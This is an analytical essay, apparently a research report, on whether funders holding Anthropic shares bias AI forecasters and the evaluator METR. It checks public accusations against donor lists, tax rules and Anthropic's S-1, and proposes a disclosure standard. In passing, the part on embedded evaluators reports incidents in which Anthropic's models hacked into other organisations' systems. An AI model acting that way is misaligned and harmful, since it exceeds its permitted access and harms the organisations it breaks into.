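Judgements such as whether to count cheating as success can also change a result far more than a small bias would. A slight preference for one company could affect dozens of METR's minor decisions without leaving a visible pattern. The evidence therefore makes a large and consistent bias in Anthropic's favour unlikely, but does not rule out a small one.

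### What other forecasters would have said

Comparing funded groups with one another also can't show what the field would look like with different funders, because donors may have chosen forecasters who already agreed with them, and the comparison leaves out the work of people who never got a grant.

Comparing the same person's forecasts before and after a grant partly avoids this problem. The AI Futures Project publishes how its members' predicted dates for AGI have changed since 2021, three years before Tallinn's fund first recommended money for it. The dates moved later during 2025, the year of the fund's largest grant, and earlier again in 2026. But new models came out in both years, so nobody can say how the dates would have moved without the money.

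A funder could get a better answer by picking twenty qualified applicants, funding ten of them at random, and paying all twenty a small fee to answer the same questions every year. Any lasting difference between the two groups' answers would probably come from the funding. To find out whether it had picked the wrong twenty, the funder would also have to pay some of the applicants it rejected before the random draw to answer the questions.

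## The public accusations, checked against the record

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control over the officials who regulate it. Clark had written in an essay that developers were growing extremely powerful systems they did not fully understand, and Sacks regarded such warnings as a commercial tactic.

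Sacks did not mention forecasters or their funders. Showing that the forecasts were honest or biased would not settle whether he is right about Anthropic's motives. His accusation is relevant to forecasting only if the alleged strategy depended on alarming forecasts and somebody paid for them.

The limited evidence about motives mostly counts against him. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were not faking their concern. Amodei was also advising Open Philanthropy in 2017, before Anthropic existed and could profit from regulation. But Anthropic can still benefit from its founders' sincere fears. The commentator Liron Shapira, quoted by Albergotti, accepted that Anthropic's staff are worried but still called its mission hypocritical, because the company gains from framing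 safety as a problem while it builds AI itself.

In 2026 Sacks criticised METR as well, publicly questioning its links to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*.

### Holly Elmore and PauseAI US

Transformer reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving gave Transformer a statement about its work with new donors but does not appear to have answered Elmore publicly.

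A refusal alone is weak evidence for her accusation about motive, since large funders turn down many groups. Coefficient Giving may think that street campaigns don't work, or that a pause is the wrong goal. Holden Karnofsky, who led its work on AI for years, has argued for helping companies do "more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". Someone who believes that would probably reject PauseAI US even if Moskovitz had never bought a share. Critics reply that Karnofsky now works for Anthropic, so his interests may have shaped his belief.

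Luke Muehlhauser gave up his seat on Anthropic's board partly because it conflicted with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that Open Philanthropy simply serves Anthropic, although an organisation can support moderate regulation and still avoid the groups that most threaten a developer.

Coefficient Giving could settle much of this by publishing its reasons. Its other grants are partial evidence. If it funds groups that seek equally strict limits through research or lobbying, it probably objects to Elmore's methods rather than her aim. PauseAI US publishes no forecasts, so even proven favouritism here would concern the funding of advocacy, not forecasting.

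### Kevin Bass's post

On 14 September 2026 Kevin Bass, who writes a Substack newsletter, posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. Amodei had just proposed that developers give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access their own employees have. Bass (2026) argued that METR could not evaluate Anthropic independently, writing that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." In his account, Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, the foundation pays for a network of groups that includes METR, and METR therefore can't risk hurting Anthropic.

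Bass added that the same money pays for the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI, and that one fortune therefore funds both the people raising alarm about AI and the people inspecting it. He asked Congress to investigate. Protos covered the post, which by then had nearly 5 million views, without checking whether it was true.

Moskovitz and Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving replied, but addressed only who holds the shares. One commenter told Berger that any Coefficient Giving director who was a large donor to METR would have an obvious conflict of interest. Moskovitz and Tuna are both directors. METR doesn't name either of them in its list of donors, but the list ends with "many others". METR does not appear to have answered Bass directly.

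### The shares

Bass is probably right that Good Ventures owns the shares, since Moskovitz says his foundation holds them all. He is wrong that they make up the majority of the foundation's portfolio. He also wrote that they were worth more than $7.7 billion, but that figure is Forbes's upper limit at the May 2026 valuation.

Even at the maximum of $7.7 billion, the Anthropic shares would be less than half of the foundation's assets. Adding that to the $10.1 billion on the foundation's latest tax return, which probably predates the gift, gives $17.8 billion, of which the shares would be 43%. Dividing $7.7 billion by $10.1 billion gives 76%, which may explain the mistake. The shares could have passed half only after Anthropic's listing in November, and only if the highest estimate of the stake is correct.

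### Who pays METR

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) makes a more careful case than Bass. He says Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, METR's former parent organisation, but doesn't say how much of the money paid for testing AI models.

The evidence that Coefficient Giving has funded METR since METR became independent is weaker. Protos looked up the Tarbell Center in Coefficient Giving's grant archive and found two awards worth $3.7 million, but it cites no award to METR. METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving among its supporters either. It would be strange for both organizations to leave out a direct grant, but either list may be incomplete. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's policy of sorting facts about its funding and its relationships with developers into six levels of secrecy, the lowest of which is public.

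Gyges writes that METR's latest funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving paid for. He suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to end up at METR, but says he can't prove it. The grant was close to a direct one if the programme's terms left almost no other possible recipient, but if RAND chose METR freely, Coefficient Giving only supplied the money.

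METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. If the $10 million is part of that total, it makes up 14%. If Anthropic collapsed, Good Ventures lost 43% of its assets, and every grant that depends on Good Ventures shrank in proportion, METR would lose about 6% of the new money (0.14 × 0.43). The true figure could be higher because Coefficient Giving may also contribute to METR through pooled funds, but it would have to be several times higher before METR's survival depended on Anthropic's share price.

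Bass claims that many of METR's funders would go under if Anthropic did, but many of METR's named supporters have no obvious need for Anthropic to succeed. These include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

Two of METR's supporters are linked to early Anthropic investors, and Bass missed both. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants of Jaan Tallinn's money, though its 2025 award to METR was at most $548,000. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, who invested in Anthropic in the same 2021 round as Moskovitz and Tallinn. METR doesn't state on its funding page how much Schmidt Sciences gave, and Schmidt may have sold his shares.

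Bass's description would fit Epoch AI much better, because about 96% of the listed donations to Epoch AI came from Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI would be a less striking example, though, because it doesn't review Anthropic's safety claims.

### The $142 million figure

The "annualized funding commitments of $142M" in a heading of the Protos article are twice the $71 million that METR raised in six months. Doubling a half-year of commitments to estimate a full year can mislead, because donors often promise several years of support at once and then promise nothing more for a long time.

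Suppose a foundation commits $30 million to METR over three years. METR would count all $30 million when the foundation signs, but would receive $10 million a year. Annualising the commitment doubles it to $60 million, six times the amount METR would receive from it each year.

METR's plans also suggest a smaller budget. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026, or roughly $15 million in all. It had about 35 employees in September 2026, so an income of $142 million would be about $4 million per employee. METR clearly intends to grow, since it announced the money alongside plans to investigate AI incidents and pursue other ambitious projects. Spread over three years, $71 million would be about $24 million a year, but METR's yearly income can't be worked out without knowing when the donors will pay.

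### Payment and free models

METR takes no money from AI companies. METR's *Featured Research* says that the organization assesses the risks of their models for free, and its conflict-of-interest policy says that it has never been paid for an assessment that identifies a company. The "payroll" claim in Bass's post is therefore false if taken literally.

Other evaluators disagree with METR about payment. Apollo Research, which also tests frontier models, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid, as in larger and older industries. Companies pay their own financial auditors, for example. An evaluator that charges fees has clients it could lose, but refusing fees would make it depend more on donors.

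METR accepts free tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and charge for the use of their models. Gyges objects that tokens are the companies' main product and that millions of dollars' worth of them are as good as cash. He is partly right. If METR would otherwise have bought $3 million of tokens, getting them free leaves it $3 million more for salaries, but tokens it would never have bought are worth less to it. METR generally can't buy access to unreleased models at any price, however, and a developer can withhold that access.

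Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all supplied tokens, so this dependence gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with developers in general but little reason to prefer Anthropic. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR wrote that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". It was then open to gifts from developers' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now refuses such gifts.

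Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research centre with some of them. He compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated a client would normally have to step aside. The comparison is fair, and disclosing the ties doesn't resolve the problem. But the ties would exist without Moskovitz's shares, so they support Gyges's case against METR more than they support Bass's.

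### Whether anyone changed an assessment

METR certainly assesses Anthropic, as five published reviews show. Bass offered no example of a review that METR had softened.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that METR made minor changes after the company's comments without altering its conclusions, but outsiders can't compare the drafts. Readers can check the changes to the May 2026 review, because METR added an appendix to each version on how the two differ.

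The best evidence of company influence comes from METR's study of AI agents inside four developers. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had tried not to invite "salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". One reader, summarising a footnote, wrote that companies could have left the study at any time without the public learning of it. The reader also wrote that METR had been slow to contest redactions and had held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR stands by its conclusions. METR would have had the same reason to be tactful even if Good Ventures had sold its whole stake.

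### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and METR reached two agreements in autumn 2026. In September they agreed on an eight-week investigation of four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems, according to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026). The Blaze is hostile to both organisations, but its description shows that the investigation concerned past events.

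The broader agreement followed on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, much like Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. The agreement goes well beyond METR's earlier work with developers, when by its own account it had only piloted "some informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures".

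Under this agreement, Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic may still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly question them if it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the other two levels don't, including METR, which has the highest. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, so the final terms were probably a concession.

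The review by Jurkovic and colleagues appeared five days later under the old terms, because Anthropic had engaged them before the announcement.

Anthropic requires evaluators to be financially independent, including by not taking the company's money, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. As far as outsiders can tell, METR meets this condition. The condition doesn't obviously rule out evaluators whose donors own Anthropic shares.

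Gyges wrote before Anthropic announced these terms, but some of his objections still apply. Anthropic chose its own evaluator and, in his view, could remove it at will, whereas a bank can't dismiss the government supervisors Amodei had compared the evaluators to. Six people also can't watch a company of roughly 5,300. They may still find serious problems, since they can read internal documents and talk to staff, but if they found none, that would be weak evidence that none exist.

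### Journalists and whistleblowers

Bass is right that Coefficient Giving supports the Tarbell Center. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025 and says that donors don't control its reporting. Transformer, which Tarbell publishes, reported Elmore's accusation against Coefficient Giving, which is some evidence for that claim.

Bass also treated Jacob Coxon as a product of the same cycle of money and alarm. Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September with a warning that AI could end humanity. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He lost money by leaving then, which is hard to explain as part of a business model. His resignation fits better with Bass's vaguer complaint that people in this field move between the same organisations and share the same beliefs.

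### Verdicts

| Claim | Made by | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's warnings are a tactic to capture regulators | Sacks | Unsupported | Internal messages showing that its leaders don't believe them |
| Coefficient Giving denies PauseAI US money to serve Anthropic | Elmore | Undecided | The funder's notes on the decision |
| Good Ventures owns the Anthropic shares | Bass | Supported | A filing that names another owner |
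| The shares were most of its portfolio in September 2026 | Bass | Unsupported | Evidence that its other assets had lost value |
| Coefficient Giving funded METR's parent organisation | Gyges | Supported | Grant records that contradict him |
| Good Ventures' money supports METR today | Bass | Undecided | A full list of donors behind the $71 million, and the terms of RAND's grant |
| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | Bass | Unsupported | A record of payment |
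| METR can't afford for Anthropic to fail | Bass | Unsupported | Much larger grants from Anthropic investors than those now known |
| METR can't assess Anthropic independently because of the shares | Bass | Unsupported | A draft with harsher conclusions than the published review, and a link to a donor |
| The same funder supports METR and the Tarbell Center | Bass | Supported for Tarbell, undecided for METR | The same donor list |
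| METR's commitments come to $142 million a year | Protos | Unsupported | A payment schedule or a year's accounts |

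## What was disclosed, by whom and when

It is unclear whether Good Ventures' money still reaches METR, mainly because METR doesn't publish how much each donor gave. Other ties are better documented, but the evidence is scattered across company announcements, tax returns, donor lists and social media. Most of these documents were written for investors, donors or tax officials, and few for people reading forecasts.

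For such a reader, a good disclosure answers four questions:

1. Does it state the tie? Naming a funder is only a start if the tie is that the funder's principals own Anthropic shares.
2. Does it give the size? A holding of $10,000 and one of $10 billion create very different incentives.
3. Does it give the date? Readers need to know whether the tie existed while the forecasters were working.
4. Does it appear where a reader of the forecast will see it? Many more people read a study's first page than a regulatory filing.

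### What the funders have published

Anthropic first disclosed Moskovitz's investment in 2021, when it named him, Tallinn and Schmidt among its investors. It gave only the total for the round. In a statement of September 2026, quoted by Protos, Moskovitz confirmed that his foundation holds the shares, but did not say how many there are or when he donated them. He was answering Kevin Bass's accusations, so few readers of forecasts would have come across the statement. Tallinn has explained at length why he invests in developers, but not how much he owns.

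Coefficient Giving publishes the recipient, purpose and amount of its grants. Its staff report their relationships with grantees internally, but it does not normally publish those relationships.

Internal reporting can improve decisions about grants, but it doesn't help the public judge a forecast. It is also least useful for the largest conflict, Moskovitz and Tuna's investment in Anthropic, because everyone at Coefficient Giving presumably knows about it already. A reader of an FRI survey may never have heard of Moskovitz or Tuna.

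### Good Ventures' tax return

According to Protos, Good Ventures named hundreds of publicly traded stocks in its latest available tax return, but not its individual private investments. Anthropic was still a private company then, so its absence from the return is almost no evidence of whether Good Ventures held a stake in it.

If Good Ventures received the shares, its 2025 return should be more informative. A private foundation must attach a schedule of its large contributors that describes any property they gave, with its estimated value and the date of the gift. Unlike ordinary public charities, it cannot withhold donors' names from the public version. The schedule should therefore name Moskovitz or Tuna as the donor and give a value, although Good Ventures might describe the gift too vaguely to identify Anthropic.

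That value would also help show how large the stake was. A figure near $500 million would support the higher estimate, and a figure near $160 million would support the lower one. This evidence would be approximate, because an appraiser may have reduced the value to reflect that the shares were hard to sell.

If Good Ventures uses the calendar year, its 2025 return was due by mid-November 2026, even with the longest automatic extension. The foundation must give a copy to anyone who asks.

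Because of Anthropic's listing, Good Ventures' return for 2026 should name the company if Good Ventures owns the shares at the end of that year and continues to name its listed stocks. The public may not see that return until November 2027. Any quarterly report of Good Ventures' listed shares for the end of 2026 would be due sooner, by mid-February 2027.

### Epoch AI's donor list

Epoch AI publishes the most useful donor list of the three groups compared here. It gives the month and amount of nearly every donation of at least $70,000, and it identifies three gifts, totaling $1.1 million, as coming from donor-advised funds. Outsiders might otherwise have been unable to trace that money to the donors.

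Listing a funder's name reveals a tie only to readers who know who the funder is. Epoch AI lists Leopold Aschenbrenner's $200,000 without mentioning his AI hedge fund, and Tallinn's $600,000 without mentioning Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna don't appear on the page because they give through Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI does disclose on the page that it owns AI stocks.

Epoch AI also disclosed OpenAI's funding of its FrontierMath test too late. It released the test in November 2024 but did not reveal the funding until December, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI later said that its contract had restricted what it could disclose, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. It now promises to disclose industry sponsorship and agreements that give companies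 access to data.

### METR's names without amounts

METR names seventeen supporters on its *About* page, counting "individuals from Jane Street" as one. It gives no amounts or dates, so the list doesn't show how much METR depends on any one of them. Each could have given an equal share, about 6% of the total, or one could have given nearly all of it.

Some of the names, such as the Audacious Project and the two pooled funds, also stand for many donors. Anthropic listed the trading firm Jane Street among the investors in its September 2025 round. The trading firm's staff may have no personal stake in Anthropic, and METR doesn't mention the firm's investment.

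METR recommends that most people donate through the website Every.org. According to METR's *Why donate?*, Every.org passes these gifts on in unrestricted batches. Batching may make it harder for METR to enforce its ban on donations from developers' employees, unless Every.org tells METR who gave.

METR has done better at disclosing its ties to the companies it assesses. When OpenAI had the right to approve a post and Anthropic had the right to veto a review, METR said so in the post and the review themselves, where readers are most likely to see it. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has also described a more general dependence in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, a forum post about donating. She wrote that several developers gave METR free access to models for research even when it was not evaluating them.

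### The AI Futures Project's unnamed donor

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project said on its website that it was "funded entirely by charitable donations and grants", and named no donor. By late November it named the Survival and Flourishing Fund and "a major individual donor" as its main funders. The newer wording discloses the tie to Tallinn's fund, but not his Anthropic shares or the individual donor's name.

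The AI Futures Project published the amounts on a different website, Manifund. Its September 2025 update there put the private donors' gifts at $3.05 million, about twice the grant from Tallinn's fund. The major donor may have given nearly all of that or only part of it, or may have given at another time.

Readers can't tell whether the donor works for a frontier developer, owns shares in one or has no connection with the industry. The project states no rule against taking money from developers' employees, and it has accepted at least one such gift, from Neel Nanda, then a researcher at Google DeepMind. He made what he called a token donation on Manifund and publicly explained his reasons. He admired *AI 2027* but thought its timeline was much too fast.

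The project's own tax return may show the size of the major gift. The project is a public charity, so it can remove donors' names from the public version, but it must normally leave in the amounts of large contributions. If the 2025 return shows one gift of $3 million, readers will know that the project depends heavily on one person.

The AI Futures Project has disclosed more about its staff's jobs than about their investments. In February it disclosed that Jonas Vollmer, its chief operating officer, also helped to manage Macroscopic Ventures, an AI venture fund and charitable foundation. It didn't name the companies the fund had invested in. By November, Vollmer was no longer on the team page. The project still mentions that Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, but not whether he has kept his OpenAI equity.

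### What Anthropic had to reveal

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to inform people deciding whether to buy its shares. On the first page, Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as "an independent body of financially disinterested trustees", because the trust's power to appoint directors matters to investors. Investors are not normally concerned with the finances of a forecasting group's donors.

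US securities rules require a company to disclose the shareholdings of its directors, its top executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting stock. Anthropic had about 6.63 billion Class A shares before the offering, according to Financial Express. A 5% holding would have been about 331 million shares, worth $27.5 billion at the listing price. The estimated $3 billion to $12 billion stake of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation would be about 0.5% to 2.2% of the class, if it consists of Class A shares.

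Anthropic disclosed only two significant outside shareholders in its prospectus, Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent company), according to Asianet Newsable. Anthropic did not name investors who held less than 5% and were not selling. Asianet Newsable's report mentions Tallinn and Schmidt as investors, but both men's investments had been public since 2021.

None of the early investors, including Tallinn and the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, sold shares in the offering. Existing shareholders offered 23.6 million shares in total, and Financial Express reports that the seven founders offered 3,378,378 each, which adds up to the same total. The filing doesn't rule out earlier private sales by the investors.

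The filing includes much smaller holdings if they belong to an insider. For example, a company that the director Vas Narasimhan owns with his wife bought $9,999,614 of preferred stock, which became 169,770 ordinary shares worth about $14 million at the listing price. Even the lower estimate for Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake is more than 200 times as large.

Anthropic also disclosed that a donor-advised fund (a type of charitable account) set up by another director, Reed Hastings, might buy up to $300 million of shares in the offering. It included 4.6 million shares owned by donor-advised funds, worth about $384 million at the listing price, in Dario Amodei's holding because he can vote them. That figure doesn't show who donated the shares or which charities will benefit.

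### Karnofsky in the S-1

The stake of Karnofsky's household is much easier to find, because he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Her holding of 241.4 million shares includes stock options and restricted stock that belong to him, according to Financial Express, so he has equity of his own as well as an interest in hers. A holding in this table generally includes only the options and restricted stock that a person can turn into shares within 60 days, so he may have more that he can't yet claim.

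Karnofsky's job should also appear in the S-1, in the section on dealings with insiders and their relatives. A company must describe any transaction worth more than $120,000 in which a close relative of an executive has a significant interest, including a salary paid to the relative. Karnofsky started work in January 2025, within the period the section must cover, and his pay almost certainly exceeded $120,000.

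Mathews and Goldman reported Karnofsky's job at Anthropic in February 2025, twenty months before the company filed its S-1. Open Philanthropy was still publishing forecasts and funding forecasters at the time, and Karnofsky may still have been on its board. Readers would have learned more from a dated note on Open Philanthropy's website than from the S-1.

### The four questions applied

| Disclosure | Tie to a developer | Size | Date | Where it appears |
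|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2021 announcement | Names Moskovitz, Tallinn and Schmidt | Total for the round only | Yes | Company news |
| Moskovitz's 2026 statement | Yes | No | Not of the gift | Public reply to a critic |
| Coefficient Giving's grant pages | Relationships not normally included | Amount of the grant | Date of the grant | Funder's website |
| Good Ventures' latest available return | No | Private holdings grouped together | Year of the return | Tax filing |
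| Epoch AI's donor list | Its own AI stocks, but not its donors' | Donations, but not its stocks | Month of each donation | Separate funding page |
| METR's donor list | No | No | No | *About* page |
| METR's company assessments | METR's ties to the company | Terms of access or approval | Date of the assessment | In the publication |
| AI Futures Project's current page | No | No | No | *About* page |
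| AI Futures Project's 2025 update | No | Two totals | Month | Fundraising page |
| Anthropic's S-1, on Karnofsky's household | Yes | Combined with his wife's | 30 September 2026 | Securities filing |
| Anthropic's S-1, on Moskovitz and Tallinn | Not named as shareholders | No | No | Securities filing |

METR's assessments are the only entry in the table that discloses the tie in the publication it could affect. The other disclosures appear elsewhere, and a reader usually has to know already what to look for to find them.

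### One study and five documents

Consider an official who reads FRI's study of the economic effects of AI. To find the financial interest behind it, she would have to connect five pieces of information:

1. FRI's researchers acknowledge a grant from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in the first footnote.
2. Coefficient Giving explains on its website that it works for Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna.
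3. Anthropic's 2021 announcement names Moskovitz as an investor.
4. Moskovitz's 2026 statement places the shares in the couple's foundation.
5. Forbes's estimates give a rough idea of how many shares there are.

All five are public. But if half the readers at each step went on to the next, one in sixteen of those who read the footnote would reach the estimates. The official would also have to know about Anthropic before she had any reason to look for its investors.

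These ties can go undisclosed without anyone concealing them. FRI knows who paid for its study but may not know what its funder's donors own. Good Ventures knows what it owns but doesn't write the forecasts, and Anthropic knows its shareholders but has no reason to follow their donations.

Neither securities rules nor foundation tax rules require a funder to tell readers that it owns shares in a company its grantees write about.

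A future tax return from Good Ventures could show nearly the whole chain. Private foundations must list both their investments and the grants they pay, so the return for 2026 might include Anthropic shares and a grant to a forecasting group. The grant won't appear if another body that awards grants on Coefficient Giving's advice paid the forecasters. Even if the return listed both, it would be long, and few readers of forecasts would open it.

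Public information links one of the AI Futures Project's two main funding sources, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to Tallinn, and links Tallinn to Anthropic. The other source is identified only as "a major individual donor". Nobody has published the donor's name, so readers can't trace any ties between that donor and AI developers.

FRI's footnote follows ordinary academic practice. Researchers usually name their funder and disclose their own financial interests, but they don't investigate their funder's investments. This works well enough when the funder is a government or a foundation with thousands of small holdings, but less well when the research is about AI and a stake in one AI developer may make up a quarter to half of the foundation's assets.

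One extra sentence would fix most of this: "The foundation behind most of our funder's money owns more than $1 billion of Anthropic shares." Adding a date would answer all four questions. Coefficient Giving could supply the wording in its grant agreements so that forecasters wouldn't have to guess. A threshold like $1 billion would need updating less often than an exact value.

The main drawback of a standard notice is that some readers would dismiss a sound study after seeing it. Bass drew conclusions about METR that the evidence didn't support, and a notice could encourage others to do the same. But Bass had no such notice, and he reached those conclusions partly because the available facts were so hard to put together. A short explanation of who chose the questions and who controlled the results would help readers judge how much the shares mattered.

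### Donors' privacy

Donors have good reasons to stay anonymous. A known donor may receive hundreds of requests for money, or harassment from people who dislike the cause. Some donors think it is wrong to seek credit for giving. Disclosing relationships, such as shared homes and engagements, can also expose people who never chose a public role.

US law gives these reasons considerable weight. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their largest donors' names to the state, because the rule burdened people's freedom to associate. But the case concerned what a government may force charities to reveal, and a forecasting group that wants the public to trust its work can still choose to publish more.

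A strict disclosure rule could also cost a small group most of its income. If the AI Futures Project insisted on naming its major donor, that person might stop giving. Readers would know who paid for the project's forecasts, but it would depend even more on Tallinn and might be less independent.

The case for naming donors is that officials cite forecasts when they argue for laws, and they should be able to find out whether someone who would gain or lose from the law paid for the forecast. This applies even when the forecaster is an expert, because a well-informed forecaster can still depend on a donor with a stake in the law.

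Whether to publish a donor's name should depend heavily on the size of the gift. There is little reason to name someone who gives $500 to a group with a budget of millions, because they have almost no influence over it, but a donor who supplies a third of the budget could force layoffs by withdrawing their support. Epoch AI's $70,000 threshold is a workable compromise, although a smaller group might need a lower one.

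Groups could also disclose a donor's interests without naming the donor. The AI Futures Project could ask its major donor to declare any job at a frontier developer and any shares in one above a stated value, then publish the answers anonymously. An outside accountant could check the declaration. A donor with no such ties would lose nothing, and readers would have less reason for suspicion. Otherwise, readers would at least know that a conflict existed and roughly how large it was.

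This would not work for every donor, because so few early Anthropic investors give to AI safety that "a large shareholder in Anthropic" might identify one of them immediately. A broader description, such as "an investor in frontier developers", would make the donor harder to identify but give readers less information. The project could also let donors choose between publishing their name and publishing a declaration, and decline very large gifts from anyone who refused both.
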